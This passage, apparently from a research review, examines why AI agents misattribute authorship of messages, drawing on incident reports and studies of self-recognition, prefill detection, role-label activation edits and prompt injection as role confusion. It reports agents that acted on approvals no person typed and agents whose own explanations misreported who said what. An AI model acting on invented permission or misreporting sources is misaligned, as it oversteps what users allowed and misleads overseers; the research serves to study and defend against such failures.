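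Socrates's session had gone through compaction once, so the timing may fit, and such a bug is possible. But *Compaction Ghost Bug Analysis* calls the cause a hypothesis and gives the status as "under investigation". Wadsworth, one of the three agents, compiled HoffDesk's report for an issue thread, but the copy has no issue number and no reply from OpenClaw's developers. The report is decent evidence that agents in a group chat answered out of turn, but weak evidence that any of them received another's turns as its own.

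### An agent that ignored its own name

Bob is an AI agent with a blog and a Twitter account, @TimeToBuildBob. A person called Erik reported broken links by replying to one of its tweets with "@TimeToBuildBob More 404'ing links". Bob never answered, and Erik filed an issue. Bob (2026) explains in *When Your Agent Doesn't Know Its Own Name* that the program that watches the account had passed Erik's reply to a model, which returned "IGNORE". The prompt contained the reply, its author and criteria such as relevance to "our topics", but didn't say which account was "ours".

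The model mistook the tweet's addressee rather than its author, since it knew that Erik had written it. But its context had the same gap that may have misled Flux, which perhaps didn't know which Discord ID was its own. As a result, Bob's agent did too little, whereas Flux did too much, and an omission like this is much easier to overlook.

Bob's explanation is plausible, but the fix doesn't confirm it. A complaint about broken links could have scored badly on relevance to the account's topics even if the model knew whose account it was. The new prompt tells the model both that the account is its own and that it should treat the tweet as relevant, so the prompt would help in either case. Bob's seven tests check only that the new sentence appears in the prompt, and never call a model. They also document that a tweet to a different account, @TimeToBuildBobby, would trigger the same sentence,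 a flaw Bob chose to accept. The agent would then treat a tweet to someone else as addressed to itself.

### Why the reports give no rate

People wrote these accounts because something odd or damaging had happened to them. Dwyer saw the error a few times in a single day in January, then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. That seems right, because if an agent invents a "yes" where the user would have said yes anyway, the work comes out as expected and the user may never check who approved it. Publicity has the opposite effect, since a post at the top of Hacker News prompts readers with similar stories to share them. Nobody knows which effect is larger or how many sessions had no problems.

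Most of the accounts come from users of Claude Code and Cursor, who give agents long tasks with many background notices and would have more chances to see the error. Claude's frequent appearance in the reports therefore doesn't show that it is more prone to the error than other models. The Claude Code issue had 15 reactions by early June, according to yurukusa, but that figure counts readers who clicked a reaction, not occurrences of the error.

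Agents wrote three of the accounts, those about Nimbus, the HoffDesk group and Bob. Their explanations of what went wrong are therefore model output, and Dwyer's agent showed that a model can confidently misreport who said what. The log lines, timestamps and prompts quoted in the accounts are better evidence than the explanations.

The best-supported cases are those where a company has confirmed the fault, as Cursor did, or has changed its product to guard against it, as Anthropic did. They show that the error occurs in ordinary use and that agents act on it. Measuring how often it occurs would require searching many ordinary logs for approvals that no person typed. A count by sg4tech suggests that filtering the logs is practical, since a simple filter cut 17,305 user-role entries to 2,296 that a person might have written. It would be harder to check the agents' own turns for replies in the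 user's voice and then see what the agents did next.

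## Can a model recognise its own text from the text alone?

When a returned message has no usable label, the model might still recognise its own writing from the text, an ability researchers call self-recognition. Unlike a person rereading an old email, the model can't remember writing the text, so it has to rely on regularities in it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, therefore describes the task as "amnesic authorship attribution".

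The best current models can usually tell whether a person or a model wrote a long text, and often which company made the model. This could stop an agent from mistaking its own post for a human colleague's, but not for one written by another copy of the same model, because the copy would write in the same way.

### Why the early studies disagreed

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text, according to the review of earlier work in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026). Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) then tested Meta's small model Llama 3 8B Instruct. It could pick out its own text when shown it beside a similar model's, but did less well when the two texts were about the same length.

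Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) that controlled its answer. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that pushing the activations one way made the model claim it wrote a text, and the other way made it deny this, whoever had written the text, so the model's claims changed without becoming more accurate.

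Models did poorly in a broader test. For *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts. In one task it said whether it had written the text, and in another it picked the writer from a list of the ten models.

The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, since each model wrote only a tenth of the texts. When the models picked from the list, they were right 10% or 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

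Most of the models rarely claimed a text as their own, and GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never did. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM, by contrast, claimed nearly half of the texts. In the list task, the models named a GPT or Claude model as the author in 94% of their answers on short texts and 98% on long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with those two families.

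For an agent in a shared channel, a habit of answering "no" when asked whether it wrote a message is worse than the accuracy figures suggest. The habit is usually right in a busy channel, because most posts come from others, but it makes the agent fail to recognise its own messages every time they come back.

St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to differences in test design. They tested up to 21 models on answers to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. The models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one. An agent that sees its own message returned in a channel has no paired text known to be from another model, so side-by-side tests probably overstate how well it could recognise the message.

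The models also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better as their own. In the side-by-side tests, a model's success at recognising its own text closely followed how often it preferred that text. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Quality didn't explain all of the results, though. When the researchers adjusted for differences in model strength, 19 of 23 model configurations still beat chance on a single text placed in a user message, although scores on single texts were mostly not far above chance.

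An agent that judged authorship by quality would tend to attribute its own clumsy posts to another agent (the self-as-other error) and claim a better writer's good posts as its own (the other-as-self error). The self-as-other error would be most likely when a post contained a mistake, which is when the agent most needs to know who has to fix it.

### What the newest models can recognise

Models have improved a lot since these tests. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked current models to name the writers of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

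However, they could hardly ever name the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. It seems to have learned what older models sound like from text that had accumulated online. If so, a new model would struggle to recognise itself, because most of its training data was written before any of its own text was available. It may only recognise that a text resembles the writing of its model family.

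Resemblance between models' writing can also lead a model to misattribute a text. The three strongest models attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's output. Kimi K2.5, the older model that Flux ran on, was easier to identify, and Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of K2.5's texts to Moonshot. But the researchers didn't test whether K2.5 could recognise its own texts.

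Telling text by people from text by models is easier. In a test on a large set of public documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. A model this good should rarely confuse the longer posts of Birch and Dana, the agent and the user in the backup example, if they were the only possible writers. But the documents in that test averaged about 750 words, and a channel post may be three words long. The researchers also asked the model who wrote each text, whereas an agent reading a channel usually has another task and isn't prompted to consider the question.

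### Information the model has but doesn't use

A model that fails to recognise its own text may still have the relevant information in its activations. Zhou and colleagues showed three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, no better than chance. But the researchers could separate each model's own texts from the others fairly well by comparing the activations the texts produced.

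The researchers collect the activations at the last word of many texts and find one set of directions that best describes the model's own texts and another that best describes texts from another source. They attribute a new text to the source whose directions fit its activations more closely, then edit the activations so that the model gives the corresponding answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

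This is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it sounds, because the added classifier decides who wrote the text and the model only outputs the result. It does show that the activations contain information the model doesn't use in its answer. Accuracy also depends on whose writing the model's text is compared with. For Qwen3-8B, it was 99.5% against human writing but only 66% against Llama's.

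Larger models can put more of this into words. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for ones that people had written. But it gave about the same probability for summaries by its base model, the version before Meta trained it to act as an assistant, as for its own.

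G. then had the model write summaries as various characters and, as its ordinary self, judge whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's, though it had written both. The model apparently recognises the style of its default character, the Assistant, rather than all the text it produces.

G. extended this to 22 characters, with each judging the others' summaries. On average, a character gave a 78% probability to having written its own summaries, but some also gave high probabilities to having written other characters' summaries. The pirate gave 97% to having written the dragon's, while the dragon gave only 30% to having written the pirate's. A model can thus make the other-as-self error because of style alone, even when no message is mislabelled.

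This matters for agents with a personality file, like those on OpenClaw. If the harness loads the file, the model is in character when it judges whether it wrote a post. If the harness doesn't load it, as might happen when a separate step reads the channel, the default Assistant might not recognise posts that the agent wrote in a more colourful voice as its own. This is a guess, since G. tested single sentences about news articles, not agents.

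A model's judgement of whether it wrote a message also seems to depend partly on the surrounding text, which changes constantly for an agent. By altering the activations only on the text before a summary, G. could raise the average probability the model gave to having written human summaries from 16% to 71%. Altering the activations on the summary itself never made the model identify human-written text as its own.

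### Signals that are present during writing

A model has more information while it is writing. At each step it assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and higher when many tokens seem plausible to it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that this entropy is three to four times lower when a model trained as an assistant continues its own text than when it continues text from elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats (a unit of entropy) on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages.

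Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that the model recognises its own text. A better test used five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats among models with about 70 billion parameters, but close to zero among those with about 2 billion. For Llama, the difference remained when the answers appeared as user messages, though it was largest when they appeared as assistant messages.

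Surprise is part of the explanation. A token's surprise, S, is −log of the probability the model gave it. When G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text, the entropy of the model's next prediction changed roughly in proportion to S − H, where H is the surprise expected under the model's prediction for the added token. A model's own words usually have low surprise, so its entropy stays low. Changing the activations that represent surprise changed the entropy as predicted, so the connection is causal.

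But low entropy can't be the whole test of authorship. G. found that Llama also has very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet correctly denies having written them.

Models seem to use another mechanism to answer the question "did you write this?" G. and Lindsey gave Llama tasks such as thinking of a food and explaining why it was interesting. The model tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. In some trials, the researchers started its answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is". (Text inserted into a model's turn this way is called a prefill.) The model then had to report whether the start of its answer was a prefill.

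To find out what the model's report of a prefill depended on, the researchers replaced the stored results of its computation on the user's request with those from a request that asked for haggis specifically, so that the model's stored intention now matched the prefill. In the five topics where the model had reliably noticed the prefill, the probability that it would report one had been between 56% and 99%. After the replacement, it fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth.

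The researchers could also do the reverse. In all eight topics they tried, they could make the model report a prefill in an answer it had chosen freely by replacing its stored intention with one that didn't match. This worked even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its answer with its earlier intention only when someone asks. Replacing only the part of the stored results related to entropy and surprise didn't change the report, so they conclude that the two kinds of recognition work differently.

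*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the text before the answer, Claude often said it had meant the word, and even made up a reason for having thought of it.

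Inserting the pattern after the forced word, while the model read the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. So Claude seems to have checked what it had been about to say, rather than just becoming more willing to accept "bread" because the idea was active. The experiment also shows how such a check can fail, since a false trace of an intention was enough to make the model claim a word it hadn't chosen. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most other Claude models.

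Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions. They found everyday questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other answer as if the model had written it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text that was its own.

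On more realistic material, the model's results depended heavily on the kind of transcript. It disowned 88% of transcripts in which its supposed earlier turns described serious misbehaviour, but that test included none of its own writing, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly disowns its own text. Its judgements were good on coding transcripts but close to chance on ordinary chats, and it relied partly on formatting tags that the test software had accidentally left in the text. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every turn in the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work. Some other models claimed successful attempts more often than failed ones, which looks like the same preference for quality seen earlier.

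Wang and colleagues also asked models simply to continue a conversation in which someone had replaced one of their turns with text they hadn't written. The models almost never mentioned the change. A returned message is a different case, because it often places the model's own text in someone else's turn. But if models seldom question text that they supposedly wrote, there is little reason to expect an agent to consider whether a post that appears to come from another agent is its own.

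### What goes missing when the message comes back

The checks Llama and Claude used both depend on the text before the answer. A model's activations come from its parameters and the text in its context. If the harness supplies the original conversation again, the model can recompute what it was about to say and compare that with what it said. If the post comes back in a new session or after compaction, the request that led to it may be gone, in which case the model has no earlier intention to compare it with.

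In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) measured how much the missing request can matter. They compared one- or two-sentence news summaries by small models with summaries by journalists. Their first test used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model on average. When Llama-3.1-8B had the original article and instructions in its context, its own summaries had lower perplexity than the journalists', and perplexity separated the two almost perfectly, with a score of 99 out of 100. Without the article and instructions, the score fell to 48, where 50 is chance, because the article is most of what makes a summary predictable to the model that wrote it.

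The article provides context here, just as the preceding exchange does for an agent's post. "It finished at 02:10" is a predictable sentence after someone has asked about the backup and a tool has returned the time. Without the question and the tool's output, the sentence is not especially predictable, even for the model that wrote it.

The summaries still contained clues to their source. Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's activations, and it scored 99 even without the article. But training it took thousands of labelled examples, and it distinguished the model's writing from people's, not from another model's. Ordinary agents don't have such a classifier.

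A returned post may also be short, or the harness may have merged it with other text. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, and they point out that an agent's context mixes the model's own words with tool outputs, documents and other people's text. We can't assume that a difference of a few tenths of a nat would persist under these conditions, or that the model could use it to decide who wrote a particular line.

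If the agent's original turn is still in the context, the agent doesn't need any of these signals. It can compare the post in the channel with the message it sent and see that the words are the same. Models do this kind of comparison well, but it again depends on a record outside the post itself.

### A twin would write the same way

Even if a future model could recognise its own style perfectly in a three-word post, it couldn't tell its own posts from those of another instance of the same model with the same instructions and personality file. The two instances have the same parameters, so in the same situation they are equally likely to write any given sentence.

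An agent and its twin may have had different experiences, so a post might mention a task that the agent knows nothing about. This is some evidence that the twin wrote the post, but it is weaker than it seems, because an agent that has lost the record of a message may also have lost the record of the task.

Copies of a model can be made to write differently. Ardoin and colleagues took two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and added a different random pattern to each one's activations as it wrote. A classifier trained on these patterns identified the right copy with a score of about 99 out of 100, although it did worse as the number of copies grew. The method requires access to the model's activations both when it writes and when someone checks the text, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally have.

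Without such a mark, the agent has to weigh other evidence. Bayes' rule shows how to do this, and why a reasonable agent could come to believe in a twin that doesn't exist. The numbers here are illustrative.

Birch finds a post in its own style, from its own account, offering to delete some files. It has no record of sending the post, so either it wrote the post or a twin did. Before considering any of this evidence, Birch gives a 5% probability that a twin wrote it, which is odds of 1 to 19. For each piece of evidence, Birch multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if a twin had written the post than if Birch had.

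The style is equally likely either way, so Birch multiplies by 1 and nothing changes. If a twin would share Birch's account, the same is true of the account. The missing record is different. A twin's post would always be missing from Birch's records, whereas Birch thinks that its own posts go unrecorded only 2% of the time. The missing record is therefore 50 times likelier if there is a twin, and the odds become 50 to 19 in favour of one:

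P(twin) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

Birch now assigns a 72% probability to a twin having written the post, up from 5%, and its arithmetic is correct. If it instead assumed that 30% of its own posts go unrecorded, the probability would be only about 15%. The two results differ only because of what Birch assumes about its own records. With these starting odds, a twin becomes the more likely explanation whenever Birch assumes that fewer than about 5% of its posts go unrecorded.

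An agent can easily underestimate that rate, because it can't see what the harness has dropped from its context. Records also tend to be lost together. If Birch finds two unrecorded posts and treats them as independent evidence, it multiplies by 50 twice and reaches 99%. But one compaction could have removed both records, in which case the second post adds almost no evidence. Flux may have made this mistake, since it saw several of its own posts come back before it started looking for its twin, but its reasoning isn't public.

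Better style recognition could even make a model more likely to believe in a twin that doesn't exist. Suppose that the post doesn't show which account made it, and that a colleague might also have written it. Birch starts with a probability of 50% for the colleague, 47.5% for itself and 2.5% for a twin. It has no record of writing the post, and the chance of that if it did write it is again 2%. If Birch can't judge style at all, it concludes that the colleague almost certainly wrote the post, and gives a twin only about 5%. If it recognises its own style perfectly, it rules out the colleague, and the probability of a twin rises to 72%. If Birch did write the post, it is probably wrong in both cases, but it looks for a copy of itself only when it can recognise its style.

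The account can settle the matter if twins don't share it. Suppose that a twin would post from Birch's account only 1% of the time, because the operator normally gives each copy its own. Birch then multiplies the odds by a further 0.01, and the 72% falls to about 3%:

| Birch's own posts that go unrecorded | Chance that a twin's post would show Birch's account | Probability of a twin |
|---|---|---|
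| 2% | 100% | about 72% |
| 30% | 100% | about 15% |
| 2% | 1% | about 3% |

To reason like this, Birch must know which account is its own and that copies rarely share an account. It can't learn either fact from the wording of the post.

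## How the role label marks text as the model's own

An agent can't tell from a post's wording whether the post is its own or a twin's. The role label may help, because the chat format marks the model's own turns "assistant". *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the label's effect inside 25 models. In 13 of them, the model represented messages with this label clearly differently from other messages, and every model that could identify which messages were its own was among the 13. The models hadn't written any of the messages, so the label alone was enough to produce these results. This suggests that if an agent's own post came back in the user role, the model would take it for someone else's.

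### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues used 150 short descriptions of things like the entries on a ledger page. The descriptions contain no "I" or "you", no instructions and no role names. Each one appeared in three versions of a conversation: as an assistant message, as a user message and as a system message. The words were the same in all three. Any difference in how a model processed them therefore came from the role word and the formatting that the model's chat template puts around a message. (A chat template is the pattern that turns a list of messages into the single stream of text a model reads.)

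A model processes text in layers, and we can treat its activations at each layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. It wouldn't mean much if the assistant and user versions of a text ended up at different points, since any change of role might move the point a little. The researchers therefore compared that distance with the distance between the user and system versions, neither of which is in the model's own role. The distance ratio is

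R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from both, R_A is 0.25. A small value means the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other.

The researchers also calculated this ratio for the user and system roles. A layer passes their test if the assistant role has the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the 75 texts they set aside for testing. If the roles were interchangeable, that would happen for about a third of the texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth passes, either on the message itself or at the point where the model begins its answer. The self-index is a difference in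 the model's internal representations that marks text in the assistant role as its own. Li and colleagues don't take it as evidence that a model has experiences.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart when they enter the model (R_A = 0.98). After the first layer, the messages have an R_A of 0.26, so the separation isn't already present in the role words. It continues through all 64 layers.

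### Having the mark and using it

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message before the question. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" for assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for user or system messages. Seven models met this threshold, and all seven had a self-index. Six others had a self-index but didn't meet the threshold, and twelve neither had a self-index nor met the threshold.

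If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the 13 models with a self-index would be

P = C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. This calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't quite. Two of the seven are versions of Qwen3.8 and two are versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the figure suggests. It also depends a little on the 80% criterion. At 70%, 16 models have a self-index and P rises to 0.024, though there is still no model that recognises its messages without one.

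The bar for recognition is low, and the seven models differ a lot in how far they clear it:

| Model | Developer | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user or system messages, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu AI | 46% | 3% |
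| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | Xiaomi | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | LG | 17% | 5% |

Every model except MiMo reasoned in writing before giving these answers. Qwen3.8-27B could also do the task without reasoning, giving "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for other messages. EXAONE, however, failed to recognise most of the messages labelled as its own. A correct role label therefore does not guarantee that a model will recognise a message as its own, even when asked directly.

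In these tests the message opened the conversation, which is an odd place for an assistant message. The researchers also tested 17 models with the message as a reply to a user's request. In that arrangement, Google's Gemma-4-31B had a self-index and recognised its messages, though it had shown neither property when the message came first. A model can therefore lack the mark in one arrangement and have it in another, so the results may not hold for arrangements nobody has tried.

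The mark also affects a model when nobody asks about authorship. At each position in a message, a model predicts the next token, and researchers can measure how much its predictions differ between two versions of the text. For a small difference δ between the last-layer activations, this divergence is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the activations. Doubling the distance should therefore quadruple the divergence. It follows that the assistant version's divergence from the outside versions, relative to their divergence from each other, should be about 1/R_A². For an R_A of 0.25, that is a factor of 16.

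The predicted and measured ratios put the 25 models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. The measured ratio rose slightly less steeply than predicted, but the difference was within the margin of error. The median measured ratio was 0.46 in models that neither had a self-index nor recognised their own messages, 1.3 in models with only a self-index, and 5.1 in models with both.

The effect also extends beyond the start of a message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the outside versions was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions halved. But the messages were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, so this may not hold for a long post.

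### Removing the mark and installing it

To find out whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it. For each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then ran the same text in both roles and replaced one version's values along those eight directions with the other's. In symbols, the edit is

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

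where x holds the activations to be edited, y those of the same text in the other role, and B the eight directions. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. Removal gives an assistant message the values of a user message, and installation does the opposite.

The researchers tried this on six of the seven models that recognised their own messages, testing one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, both with and without reasoning. Removal reduced the rate of "you" answers for assistant messages to 7% or less in every case. Installation made every model more likely to claim a user message as its own, but the size of the effect varied widely. In MiMo, it more than closed the gap between the two kinds of message. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it closed only 9% of the gap, or 21% when the researchers edited 64 directions instead of eight. GLM-5.3-Flash evidently needs the mark to claim a message but also relies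 on something that the edit doesn't supply.

Removal thus produced a laboratory version of the self-as-other error, and installation produced a laboratory version of the other-as-self error. Neither edit seems to have confused the models in general, since they could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers with at least 93% accuracy. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points.

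### The secret game

An agent in a channel has to work out who "I" is to act on messages like "I'll take the backups", though it rarely has to answer a direct question about who wrote something. Li and colleagues tested something similar with a number-guessing game. The system message explains that one player, the setter, picks a secret number and the other guesses it. The next message is an announcement such as "I'm the setter for this game", and a user message then tells the model that it is its turn. The model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead" if the announcement is in the assistant role, but should guess a number if it is in the user role.

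Before any edits, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and both gpt-oss models got this right in every trial game. The MiMo and EXAONE models nearly always acted as the setter, even when the user had made the announcement, so the researchers ran no edits on them. These two were also the weakest of the seven at recognising their own messages.

The edits had large effects on OpenAI's models. gpt-oss-120b had always acted as the setter after an announcement in its own role, but after removal it never did in 100 games. Installation made gpt-oss-20b act as the setter after a user's announcement 56 or 72 percentage points more often, depending on the wording of the rules. The edits changed which role the models took in the game, even though the words of the announcement stayed the same and nobody had asked the models who wrote anything.

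Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour was harder to change. When it didn't reason, removal had no effect and installation shifted its behaviour by 5 or 25 points. When it did reason, installation had no effect and removal shifted its behaviour by 41 or 4 points. Across the whole experiment, five of the 18 edits had no effect, and none shifted a model's behaviour in the wrong direction. One possible reason for the failures is that the researchers never edited the role word itself. The word "assistant" or "user" still preceded the announcement and could have indicated the model's role.

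### How much depends on the template

The role word may matter less than the formatting around it. When Qwen3.8-27B isn't reasoning, its chat template puts an empty reasoning block before the text of each earlier assistant message, but not before user or system messages. When Li and colleagues used a template setting that omits this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the message was still in the assistant role. The assistant version was now distinct at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the model. By the researchers' criterion, the model no longer had a self-index.

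However, the mark is not just a response to that block. Installation made models claim user messages, which don't have the block. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned before answering, it still claimed 63% of its own messages without the block. The gpt-oss template adds different formatting, and hiding it from the model lowered the rate of "you" from 77% to 61% in gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% in gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft's phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index without any extra formatting, though neither recognises its own messages.

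All seven models in the table above have templates that add something to assistant messages besides the role word. Such an addition isn't strictly necessary for recognition, since Gemma-4-31B's template adds nothing and the model recognised its messages when they answered a request. But the pattern complicates Li and colleagues' conjecture that the mark forms when developers train a model to act as an agent. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index.

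The templates of the two older models also don't add the empty block, so part of the difference could come from the template. The template probably doesn't explain all of it, because the older models with reasoning claimed at most 2% of their messages, while the newer model without the block claimed 63%.

A correct role label may therefore not be enough for a model to recognize its own turns. A developer who removes leftover reasoning from the context to save space could weaken that recognition without changing any labels.

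### When the agent's own message has the wrong label

Li and colleagues compare the self-index to the way animals tag signals they produce themselves. A singing cricket, for example, suppresses its response to its own chirps. The cricket's tag comes from the act of chirping, but the model's comes from the role label that the harness puts on the text, regardless of who wrote it. Because of that label, the models in the study treated neutral descriptions as their own.

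In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models rated identical research proposals differently depending on which author the label named, while the actual author made no significant difference.

If Birch posts "I'll delete the old backups" and the harness later presents that post in the user role, the post should lack the mark and read as someone else's. The secret game, in which the gpt-oss models gave up the part of the setter, suggests that Birch might then conclude that another agent had taken the job, and not do it.

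This remains an inference, because Li and colleagues didn't test agents, which they call "the natural next case", or returned messages, the tool role or Kimi K2.5, the model behind Flux. Their only model from Moonshot was the much smaller Moonlight-16B-A3B, which had a self-index at the 70% criterion but not at 80%. It answered "you" 66% of the time for assistant messages and 59% for others, so it tended to claim all messages as its own, which is the opposite of what Flux did. We can infer very little about K2.5 from these results.

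An agent's original turn may also still be in its context when the copy comes back. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by planting a wrong step in a model's reasoning, then repeating it word for word as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these repeats made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim openly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. So models can treat a copy differently from the original even when both are in context. In the one model where the researchers checked, part of the effect came simply from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The researchers didn't ask the models who had written the claim.

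Even correct labels may become less useful as a conversation gets longer. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a series of word pairs. For some pairs the model made up the second word, and for others it copied a word the user had supplied. When asked within the same trial who had supplied the second word, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback on their answers, they were right about only 38% of those words, which is worse than guessing, and about 76% of the user's words.

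The models often attributed their own words to the user, although the conversation still had its role labels. Finding a word in an assistant message wasn't enough to identify its source, because the model might have copied it from the user. The model also had to check whether the user wrote it first.

### Labels in plain text

A harness that puts an agent's post in the user role can still add a line of text saying who wrote it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, provide some indirect evidence on how such a line compares with a role. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and recorded which one each model followed. One instruction was labelled as the operator's policy and appeared in either the system message or a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed this instruction less often when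 it came first in the system message than when it came first in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

So a plain-text label in the user role can have a considerable effect. But the chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system message (or its equivalent in gpt-oss), and the policy's position next to them may have caused some of the difference. In other kinds of task, the gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it had the real role.

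Laddha and colleagues measured obedience, and a model may obey a message without attributing it to anyone. One of their instructions, a user message labeled "Your saved note from an earlier session", resembled a returned message. They recorded whether models followed the note, but not whether the models treated it as their own.

Their results also suggest that how a harness groups messages affects which instructions a model follows. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the cases where they followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, they did so in 23% to 63% of such cases. This could affect agents on OpenClaw, which puts several channel posts in one block.

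### Style against label

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models also judge the source of a text by its style, even when the role label contradicts it. This finding and the self-index results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Li and colleagues used texts in a neutral style and kept the wording the same in every role, so only the label and its formatting could make a difference. Their experiment therefore shows that the label has an effect, but not how strong that effect is against a distinctive style.

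In the entropy experiment described earlier, G. and Lindsey varied both the source of the text and its role label. Llama's own text and the assistant role each lowered the model's entropy. Style and label therefore seem to be separate cues that can reinforce or counteract each other.

How closely a model's response to its own style is tied to the role label may depend on training. G. and Lindsey examined OLMo-3 32B, whose developer publishes versions from successive stages of training. The base version had about the same entropy on its own text as on others'. After training on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text in the assistant role, but higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text in the user role. Once the developer had trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, entropy was lower on its own text in the user role too, and reinforcement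 learning on tasks with checkable results increased the difference. A model trained only up to the example-answer stage might not recognize its own style in a returned post at all.

Combining the two cues gives four cases:

| | The model's own style | Another style |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant role** | An ordinary earlier turn | Text that someone inserted into the model's turn |
| **User role** | A returned message | An ordinary message from someone else |

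Inserted text is the opposite case from a returned message, because it carries the model's own label but the model didn't write it. A style unlike the model's own can lead the model to notice the insertion despite the label. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it.

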